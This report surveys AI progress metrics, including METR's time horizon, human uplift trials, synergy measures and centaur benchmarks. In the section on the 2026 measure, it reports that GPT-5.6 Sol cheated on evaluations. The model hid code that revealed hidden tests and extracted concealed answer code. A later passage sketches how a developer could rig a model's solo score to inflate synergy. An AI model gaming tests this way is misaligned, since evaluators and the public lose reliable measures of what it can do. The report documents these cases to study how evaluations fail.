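# Progress metrics that would reward AI for assisting people rather than working alone

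## What progress metrics reward today and what the alternatives would reward

A progress metric for artificial intelligence (AI) is a number that people use to compare AI systems and track how they improve. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and investors, journalists and governments take them as a sign of what the technology can do. Most come from automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The system works on each task alone, and a program or another model scores the result.

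In much everyday use of AI, a person checks and changes what the system produces. A programmer asks for a function, reads it and rewrites two lines, or a doctor overrules a suggested diagnosis. Some researchers therefore want the field to measure how well AI systems help people with such work, and to count improvement there as progress. The effect of this change is easiest to see with the time horizon, one of the most widely cited existing measures.

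### How the time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the metric because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, whereas people readily understand the difference between a five-minute job and a day's work.

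The test is an agentic benchmark, in which the model acts over many steps instead of giving a single answer. A surrounding program, the scaffold, gives the model tools and returns the result of each action so that the model can act again. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a criterion of success that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It runs the agent six times on each task, and reviewers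 examine runs that software or staff have flagged as possible cheating.

At this point each task has a human time and a success rate. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, k governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. At t = h the fraction is exactly one half. Take a made-up agent with h = 8 hours and k = 1. Its predicted success is 80% on a two-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. (METR reads an 80% horizon off the same kind of curve, but publishes none at 99%, which would take many more tasks and very short ones.)

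A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a task that takes a freelancer or a new hire two hours would probably take somebody who knows the code less time. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

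This calculation uses people only to measure time. It does not include how well a person does when working with the system. An agent gains nothing by asking a good question halfway through, because nobody is there to answer. Two agents that pass the same automatic check get the same score, even if a colleague could confirm one result in a minute and would need a day to confirm the other.

### Where the measure stood in 2026

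Researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly posted the chart of time horizons against release dates. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. During 2026, however, the models became too capable for the benchmark's tasks to measure them well.

To find where a model's success curve crosses 50%, an evaluator needs tasks the model mostly completes and a fair number it mostly fails. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Even 31 was soon too few. In March Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours,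 with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a separate difficulty. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested on the same standard scaffold. By cheating, METR (2026) means that a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted concealed source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three treatments of such runs:

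| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The choice of scoring rules changed the headline number by a factor of more than twenty. METR also thinks that the cheating rate varies with the prompts and the exact wording of the task.

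Two later re-analyses examine the use of human time as the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to replace METR's straight-line relation between log human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The speed of the trend proved more reliable than any one model's horizon. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift individual horizons by a factor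 of 2.3 either way.

METR has been changing its tests in response. In September it tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a dataset of conceptual arguments and a contest in training small language models quickly (METR, 2026). On November 20 it published a revised chart with a report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, though most of the human times behind that figure are estimates. Results were weaker where the work called for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations,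 its staff found none of them good enough to use. People graded tasks like this one, but the agent still did the work alone.

### Assistive and autonomous systems

An assistive system is an AI system built and used so that a person directs the work and decides what to accept. An autonomous system carries a task from instruction to finished result without a person taking part. Most products fall between the two. A coding tool that proposes the next line is close to the assistive end. An agent that takes a bug report and delivers a repair overnight is close to the autonomous end, though slightly less so if it needs approval before it changes certain files. The same model can serve in all of these roles, because where a system falls depends as much on the product around the model and the user's habits as on the model itself. For example, an assistive tool becomes an autonomous one if the user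 accepts every suggestion without reading it.

One reason to reward AI for assisting people is safety, because a person who directs the work can stop it or refuse the result. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, warn that AI developed to replace human labour and thought could disempower humanity. They base this warning on earlier writing and ran no experiment to test whether evaluating human-AI teams would make anyone safer. Control also depends on what the person does, and a supervisor who approves everything provides very little of it.

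Employment and skill are another concern. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the economic distinction between technologies that complement labour and those that substitute for it. Complements tend to make workers more productive and create new tasks, and can raise wages, while substitutes can displace workers and lower pay for the skills that machines take over. Kulveit and colleagues would also like AI partners that people learn from, which few benchmarks measure. However, AI that assists workers can still reduce employment. If a tool lets each translator finish twice as much work and demand stays the same, clients need fewer translators.

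The case from usefulness has the most direct evidence. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others, which showed that maximising a model's standalone accuracy can lower the value of a human-AI team's work, because people struggle to predict when a highly complex model will be right. They also cite Chen and Chan's 2024 study of creative work, in which non-experts who used a language model as a sounding board for their own drafts came closer to expert quality, while experts did worse when the model wrote the main content for them. Still, an assistive system is not always more useful, since a person who only wants a job done may be best off with a system that needs no attention.

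### The argument that benchmarks steer research

In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) start from the premise that benchmarks "direct research in the field" and note that current ones commonly test systems without humans. They propose centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and the evaluator scores the joint result. They model this result as the output of a "centaur production function", whose inputs include the human and the AI. They expect that centaur evaluations would turn development toward augmenting people, would let evaluators test qualities such as interpretability and helpfulness directly, and could be harder and more realistic than current tests.

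Kulveit and colleagues explain that machine-learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline, so research effort goes into whatever raises that score. Asking a clarifying question does not raise it, and neither does admitting uncertainty, adapting to a colleague's level of expertise or explaining a result so that the colleague can find the mistake in it. These abilities stay underdeveloped, and the field ends up competing to match human output at lower cost. If researchers competed on team performance instead, they would have a reason to work on the neglected abilities. As Kulveit and colleagues read them, Haupt and Brynjolfsson mainly seek an economy in which human labour stays relevant. Kulveit and colleagues share that aim and also expect team evaluation to make the systems more cooperative.

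Benchmarks plausibly steer AI development, but the size of the effect is largely unmeasured. They have some influence, since developers advertise their scores. But developers may pursue autonomy because customers will pay for it, and benchmarks may simply reflect that demand, in which case a new leaderboard would change little. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that economic models explain the direction of technical change by prices and policy, and seldom examine leaderboards or publication norms.

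Neither paper calls for an end to tests of systems working alone. Kulveit and colleagues say that standalone evaluation answers a different question from team evaluation, and they object that the field often treats the standalone question as the only one worth asking. They give the example of a self-driving car, which needs testing by itself even though it will share the road with human drivers and have human operators monitoring the fleet. They propose three tiers: standalone benchmarks for quick screening; substitutes for team evaluation, such as simulated users (language models that play the human participant), while a design is still changing; and real participants for systems close to deployment, since human studies are slow and expensive.

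Safety work needs to test AI both alone and with people. METR gives priority to time-horizon measurements that feed into assessments of risk from autonomous AI, and those assessments require testing the model without human help. To assess the risk that somebody will use a model to design a biological weapon, evaluators need to test the person and the model together. Kulveit and colleagues count such misuse evaluations as team evaluations already in use, with a harmful goal instead of a useful one.

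### Goodhart's law and the candidate measures

Once people aim at a measure, it becomes a worse guide to what they wanted it to track, because they find ways to raise the score without improving the underlying quality. This is Goodhart's law, and it applies to any measure influential enough to steer research. In one crude instance, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed hidden tests, so a higher pass rate no longer meant more skill at programming. Measures of assistance are open to the same problem. A developer who wants to show a large benefit to users can, for example, pick tasks that people do very badly without help.

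The main candidates are these:

- Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with the AI system than without it.
- Synergy is how much the human-AI team outperforms the better of the person alone and the AI alone, and it can be negative.
- Reliability is whether a system succeeds consistently across repeated runs and small changes, as distinct from its average success.
- Scores for abstention and deferral give a system credit for declining to answer, or for passing a case to a person, when the chance of being wrong is too high, and weigh this against coverage, the share of cases that it does answer.
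- Verification cost is the human time or money needed to establish whether an AI output is right.
- Oversight load is the human attention that a system needs per task while it works, counted in approvals, corrections or minutes.
- Preference rankings order models by the votes of people who compare their answers.

A metric can include people and still favour AI that works alone. Suppose that people working alone score 40 out of 100 on a task, an AI system working alone scores 90, and people who have the system simply forward its answers and also score 90. Uplift is an excellent 50 points, but synergy is zero because people with the system do no better than the system alone. If a lower oversight load counts as better, that result also looks excellent, because nobody checked the system's work.

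## Measuring how much an AI system helps people in a controlled trial

To measure how much an AI system helps people, an evaluator compares people who have it with similar people who do not. Researchers call this a human uplift study, although the uplift is sometimes negative. Most are randomised controlled trials, in which participants are randomly assigned to get the system or not, as in medical trials of drugs. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies of language models. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

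### Running a trial

The evaluator first recruits participants who resemble the people the result is about. Cost often makes this difficult. One of the experts studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Participants also differ in their skill with AI, and a beginner may gain little from a tool that would help them a great deal after six months' practice. An evaluator can measure participants' experience, train the beginners, and randomise beginners and experienced users separately so that each arm of the trial has the same mix of the two.

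Next, the evaluator should set the tasks, before anyone knows who will have AI. Some earlier field studies of programmers instead counted lines of code or submitted changes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI can raise such counts without more work getting done, for example by writing wordier code.

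A trial can randomly assign AI by person or by task. If each participant has AI throughout or not at all, the trial needs many people because their abilities differ so much. By the standard formula, a trial with the median of 110 participants, split evenly and scored once each, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.53 standard deviations (2.8 × √(4/110)) and will often miss smaller ones. If each person does some tasks with AI and some without, most of the differences between people cancel out, though habits picked up with AI may carry over to the other tasks.

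The size of the uplift depends on which other tools the control group can use. Becker and colleagues let programmers in the no-AI condition use search engines, some of which rely on AI, but not autocomplete that runs on a language model. To calculate synergy, the evaluator also has to run the AI system alone on the same tasks and grade its work the same way.

Every participant given AI should have the same system, the same interface and the same limits on time and computation. This is difficult because developers update their models without notice. One expert saw what was nominally the same model refuse many more requests after an update. A developer can prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the study ends.

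The evaluator scores both quality and time, since a person can finish sooner by doing worse work. Graders should not know which work involved AI. Participants will know whether they are using AI, so their expectations may affect how well they do. Someone also has to check that the control group does not use a chatbot. The experts suggest monitoring, laptops that block AI sites, and an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

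Finally, everyone does new tasks of the same kind without AI. If the two groups now differ, using the system has either taught people something or weakened their skills. Kulveit and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kumar and others on people's creativity after they lose access to AI. This test requires randomly assigning AI by person rather than by task, because if it is assigned by task, every participant will have used it and there will be no comparison group.

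### The centaur production function

The centaur production function of Haupt and Brynjolfsson puts the results of such a trial into a common form. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* writes it as

Y = f(K, L)

where Y is the team's performance, K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. K is usually a number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Economists describe a firm's output in the same way, with capital as K and labour as L. Each AI system has its own f, which also depends on who the people are and what interface they use.

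The evaluator reports three results: f(0, L) for the person alone, f(K, 0) for the AI alone, and f(K, L) for the two together. Uplift is f(K, L) − f(0, L), the amount the AI adds to the person's result. The difference f(K, L) − f(K, 0) is the amount the person adds to the AI's result. Synergy is the smaller of these two differences, because it compares the team with whichever member does better alone.

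The function also gives the marginal value of a human minute, ∂f/∂L, which is how much the team's score changes when the person has one more minute. If a team scores 60 when the person has 20 minutes and 63 when the person has 30, each extra minute adds 0.3 points on average. An evaluator can estimate the marginal value by randomly assigning people different time limits. The first few minutes, when the person explains what they want, may add far more than the last few. The marginal value can be negative if people use the extra time to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

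An AI system that gains nothing from human help has a marginal value of zero, however high its score, so greater autonomy alone cannot produce a good result on this measure. A developer could still inflate the marginal value by building a system that leaves easy steps for the user, so it should be reported with the team's total score.

### How the choice of measure decides the winner

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on tasks marked out of 100, with the same people and the same time limit:

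| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 40 |
| AI alone | 55 | 70 |
| Person and AI together | 60 | 68 |
| Uplift | 20 | 28 |
| Synergy | +5 | −2 |

Model B gives more uplift than model A. But people using A score five points higher than A does alone, while people using B score two points lower than B does alone, perhaps because they sometimes overrule it when it is right.

If the law requires a person to make the decision, B is the better choice, because nobody may use either model alone. If an employer is free to automate the work, A's positive synergy is no reason to buy A, because B alone scores 70, which is higher than either team's score. Synergy is more useful for finding out whether people still contribute anything to the result. A funder who wants AI that works well with people may care about that even when a buyer does not.

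Developers can also inflate uplift and synergy in different ways. Both models are compared with the same unaided score of 40, so ranking them by uplift gives the same order as ranking them by team score. A weaker control group would make both uplifts look larger without changing that order, so a developer might choose one. Synergy increases if the AI scores lower alone and the team score stays the same. If A's developer made it stop halfway whenever no person was present, its solo score might fall from 55 to 40 while the team still scored 60. Synergy would rise from 5 to 20, but no user would be better off. Publishing the unaided, solo and team scores makes both tricks easier to spot.

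Measured synergy also tends to be too low when the person and the AI are about equally good. The evaluator subtracts the higher of their two noisy averages from the team's average, and the higher one is more likely to be an overestimate. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using separate data to decide which of the two is higher.

Uplift and synergy differed widely in a well-known trial with doctors that Goh and others published in 2024. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 74% for doctors without GPT-4, 76% for doctors with it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The uplift was two points, which was not statistically significant, and the synergy was −16 points.

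### METR's trials with programmers

In the first half of 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR ran the best-known uplift trial. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their own project for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real work that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each item would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that item.

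METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. When they worked with AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working times, including time spent on changes reviewers requested, and typically recorded their screens so that METR could check what they did. The projects accept only code of a high standard, which kept quality roughly equal with and without AI.

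The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with permission to use AI and 110 without. The researchers defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

On raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. After a regression adjusted for those forecasts, AI was estimated to make tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, which corresponds to about 16% fewer tasks per hour.

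Neither the programmers nor the specialists consulted had expected this result. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics specialists had predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning specialists 38%. The programmers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones (their forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6), so their error was specifically about how much AI would help.

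Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The recordings show that they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. The researchers warn against relying on any one of these explanations, because the sample was too small to test them separately. They also say that newcomers to a project, or people starting a new one, might well have saved time.

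The trial measured the effect of allowing programmers to use AI. In the recordings METR labelled, programmers who were allowed to use AI did not use it in 16.4% of cases. Task selection was also already a problem. One participant later wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, about holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

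This problem had become severe by the follow-up trial, which began in August 2025 with better tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported on the trial in February, with data from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Participants | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025: 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
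| From August 2025: 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. METR nevertheless thinks AI probably sped programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it says its data are an unreliable guide to the size of the change.

Many programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial lost many of the people and tasks with the most to gain, so its estimates of how much AI helps are probably too low. Some participants also abandoned tasks when the coin flip ruled out using AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

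Recording how long each task took also became difficult. Programmers would start an agent on one task and do something else until it finished, and some ran several agents at once. If three tasks move forward during the same hour, there is no obvious way to divide that hour among them. METR considers this a smaller problem than the missing people and tasks.

METR proposes several fixes. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. METR could also set the tasks itself, which would stop participants from withholding any, though they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each person to work with or without AI for the whole study would also stop participants from withholding individual tasks, but more people would refuse to take part and the estimates would be less precise. For comparing AI systems, well-paid work on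 set tasks looks like the most practical of these designs, because every system can be tested on the same tasks.

METR's other proposals, none of which uses random assignment, are to study records of how programmers use AI, to combine questionnaires with studies of how people spend their time, and to keep testing agents working alone. Questionnaires are cheap, but the 2025 trial gives strong reason to distrust the answers. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the gains are so large.

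That survey asked about value separately from speed. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains why the two differ. For example, an engineer might spend eight hours a day writing four documents and four code changes, at one hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight code changes a day. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between these figures, and is 41% if value is the square root of (documents × code changes).

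The gap widens as AI gets better. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the same three figures are 67%, 200% and 124%. People also start doing things they would never have bothered with before, and the time saved on those is large even if they are worth little. Readers of a trial therefore need to know when participants chose the tasks. A list made before they had AI tends to understate the gain in value, and a list made afterwards tends to overstate it.

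### What trials have found about synergy

METR's two trials had no AI-alone condition, so they measured only uplift. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard reference for synergy, and it pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers registered their plan in advance and accepted only experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the combination. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, and those 74 contained 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. They compared accuracy in one experiment with quality ratings in another by using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

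On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, was −0.27 when people chose among fixed options and +0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image. The figure for creation comes from only 34 effects and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

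Relative ability mattered more. Synergy was +0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

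In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, and people who are bad at it cannot. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes a mathematical result that supports this explanation. A rule for combining two opinions generally cannot produce synergy if it uses only the overall accuracy of each side. The team needs some sign of who is likely to be right in each case.

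The design of the experiments may have made it hard for participants to learn those signs. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study lasted one session, had no practice round and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten papers included such feedback in any condition. Among conditions where the AI explained its answers, average synergy was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. The estimate with feedback is uncertain (interval −0.18 to 0.48), and no study had varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes. Still, an evaluator who wants to know how a system performs with experienced users should give people practice and feedback, then report the later rounds separately.

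Most of the AI in that collection was older than today's language models. In October 2026 the same research group published *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear. Its pooled uplift is 0.53, from 1,955 effects. Only 171 of those effects, fewer than one in ten, came with a score for the AI alone, which is needed to measure synergy. For those 171, average synergy is −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The old finding has therefore held up, though results vary enormously between studies.

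*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) reaches a more positive conclusion, partly because it uses "synergy" differently. In the study, 667 participants worked on reasoning problems with and without AI. Their scores rose by 29 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 23 with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Riedl and Weidmann call this gain synergy, but this report calls it uplift because the comparison is with people working alone.

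*Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post about the study, gives scores of 71% for GPT-4o alone, 39% for Llama alone and 78% for people with Llama. Together with the gains above, these figures imply about 55% for people alone and 84% for people with GPT-4o. Synergy would then be 13 points for GPT-4o and 23 for Llama, so the weaker model would score higher, as model A did in the worked example. The calculation is rough because the blog's percentages and the researchers' estimates may not be exactly comparable.

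The more original part of the study is its use of item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each participant, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with AI, and found that the two are distinct. The strongest participants still did best with AI, but the weakest improved most. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better with AI, but no better alone. An evaluator who tests two models with different groups of people should therefore check that the groups are equally good both at the task and at working with AI.

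Even a large uplift does not show how the AI helped. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that comparing people with and without AI cannot separate substitution from real collaboration. A participant who copies the AI's answer may score the same as one who combines it with a clue of their own. The comparison also gives no information about tasks that neither the person nor the AI could attempt alone.

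In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked participants to guess a hidden word and scored each guess by its closeness in meaning to the answer. The scoring is objective even though the task is fairly open-ended, so researchers can compare people, AI and mixed groups without relying on judges' taste.

### When nobody works without AI

METR's trouble with its control group is likely to spread to other professions, and higher pay will not fully solve it. *Cyborg evals* argues that a programmer who has come to depend on AI is slower without it than programmers were before language models existed. It gives the hypothetical example of a task that took people eight hours in 2024 and would take them 20 now without AI. Uplift then rises because people have become worse at working alone. If the unaided score in the worked example fell from 40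 to 30 and people with model A still scored 60, A's uplift would rise from 20 to 30, although nobody would be doing better work.

At that point a trial can no longer measure how much better off people are than they would have been if AI had never arrived. Testing how well participants work without AI at the end of a study helps only if some of them don't yet rely on it. Human completion times recorded years ago, like those for METR's older tasks, avoid the problem, but the best models can now do most of those tasks by themselves.

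Evaluators can still compare AI systems. *Cyborg evals* proposes giving some people the current model and others the next one. No one has to give up AI, and the models rank as they would by uplift, because calculating uplift would subtract the same unaided score from both. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* used a similar design, randomly assigning professionals to models trained with different amounts of computation. It attributed 56% of the fall in task time to computation and the rest to better algorithms, a category that includes users' growing skill. Companies can also get useful comparisons by introducing a tool to some teams before others, as long as the order doesn't depend on which teams want it most. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called such staggered launches an underused opportunity.

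Evaluators can often measure synergy even when they have no control group of people working without AI. Once the AI alone is clearly better than a person alone, the AI's score is the only baseline needed. Evaluators can also measure the marginal value of a human minute without that group, because they vary the person's time and leave the AI in place.

According to *Cyborg evals*, the best chess programs and the best human players were about equal in 1997, and the programs were ahead by 2005. For a few years after that, a person with a program could still beat a program alone. Whether that advantage lasted into the 2010s is disputed, but it had gone by 2017, when AlphaZero appeared. The programs had become so strong alone that a human partner could add nothing. A synergy score by itself would have recorded this as a decline, even though the programs had not become worse partners.

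## Building a repeatable benchmark of assistance

A controlled trial shows how much one AI system helped one group of people at one time. A benchmark must also let its users compare next year's model with this year's. The evaluator can keep the tasks, the interface and the marking the same for years, but it is harder to keep the participants comparable. If teams score 60 with one model and 66 with its successor, the successor may help more, or the second group may have been better at the work.

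Benchmark designers can recruit real participants, put a weaker AI model in the person's place, or use a simulated user. Real participants provide the most direct evidence, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out that human studies are costly and hard to reproduce, and that many machine-learning teams have little experience designing experiments. The substitutes are cheap and can be used to test every new model, but their results apply to people only as far as the substitutes behave like people.

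### Turning a question set into a user test

Evaluators can borrow tasks from an automated benchmark instead of writing new ones. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) uses 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models. Models taking MMLU normally receive the whole question, but in ChatBench a person received the question and discussed it with a chatbot in their own words before choosing an answer.

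Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Some had to attempt each of the nine alone first, while others went straight to the chatbot. The main study recruited 650 crowd workers at $5 each, plus ten cents per correct answer, so basic pay totaled only $3,250. The researchers also ran each model alone 50 times on every question, which gave them all three scores needed to calculate uplift and synergy.

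GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone. With users, the gap fell to nine points when people asked the chatbot straight away and to five when they tried the question first. Standalone accuracy also poorly predicted which questions people would get right with help. The correlation was about 0.45, but it would have been at least 0.88 if only sampling noise had lowered it.

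Users restated the question almost word for word, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of the conversations. Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone, and found that the model had given the user the right answer in just 36% of them. Users often asked a slightly different question or left out information that the problem needed. A model that noticed the omission and asked about it would have gained points in those cases.

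Having people answer first also shows how the AI affected their judgment. After using the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, calls the second kind of change "changed-to-wrong" and recommends recording it, along with how often people accept wrong advice. Two models with the same team score could differ substantially on both measures.

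Evaluators cannot score a new model on recorded conversations, because what a user types next depends on the model's last reply. Each new model needs new participants. Evaluators can make the results comparable by retesting the same older model with every new group and reporting how far the new model beats it.

### Tasks meant to need both a person and an AI

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses programming tasks designed to be too hard for either a person or a model to do well alone, whereas MMLU questions were written for one test-taker. Vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code make the tasks hard for models, while repetitive work and unfamiliar algorithms make them hard for people. Software generates individual tasks from 45 templates, varying the details.

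A template entered the benchmark only if a baseline model solved at most one of 20 tasks made from it, and each of several other leading models solved at most one of ten. The researchers then recruited 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each participant did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and had an hour for each task. The AI-alone results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.

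| Who did the work | Attempts | Passed every test | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 450 | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
| AI alone, with a researcher fixing procedural failures only | 450 | 2.89% | 1.70% to 4.88% |
| Person alone | 90 | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| Person and AI together | 90 | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

Uplift and synergy were both about 12 percentage points, because people were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that synergy tends to be positive in that situation, and here the selection rule created that situation. The result shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are in real programming. The tasks also depended less on the AI than on the person. On the easy ones, people passed 36.7% alone and 43.3% with help. The benefit was clearer on the hard ones, where the pass rate rose from 6.7% to 23.3%.

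CentaurEval does not yet rank models as assistants. It compares five models on 450 fixed tasks that each model does alone, so a developer who raises that score has made a model better at programming on its own. Ranking assistants would mean repeating the human study with each model, and 90 attempts per model would be far too few. At a pass rate near 31%, two models would have to differ by about 19 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (2.8 × √(2 × 0.31 × 0.69/90)). Detecting a five-point difference would take roughly 1,340 attempts with each model.

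The tasks also go out of date. Luo and colleagues chose tasks that models could not do in mid-2025, and they acknowledge that better agents may solve some without help. The evaluator can replace those tasks, but then a score of 31% on one edition cannot be compared with 40% on the next. Choosing tasks that existing models failed also favours newer models, which were not part of the selection. One remedy is to keep the old tasks and record when AI alone catches up with the team. Another is to use tasks that depend on information no model could work out, such as what the person wants from a holiday, so that better models would still need to ask.

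### Scoring quality against interaction cost

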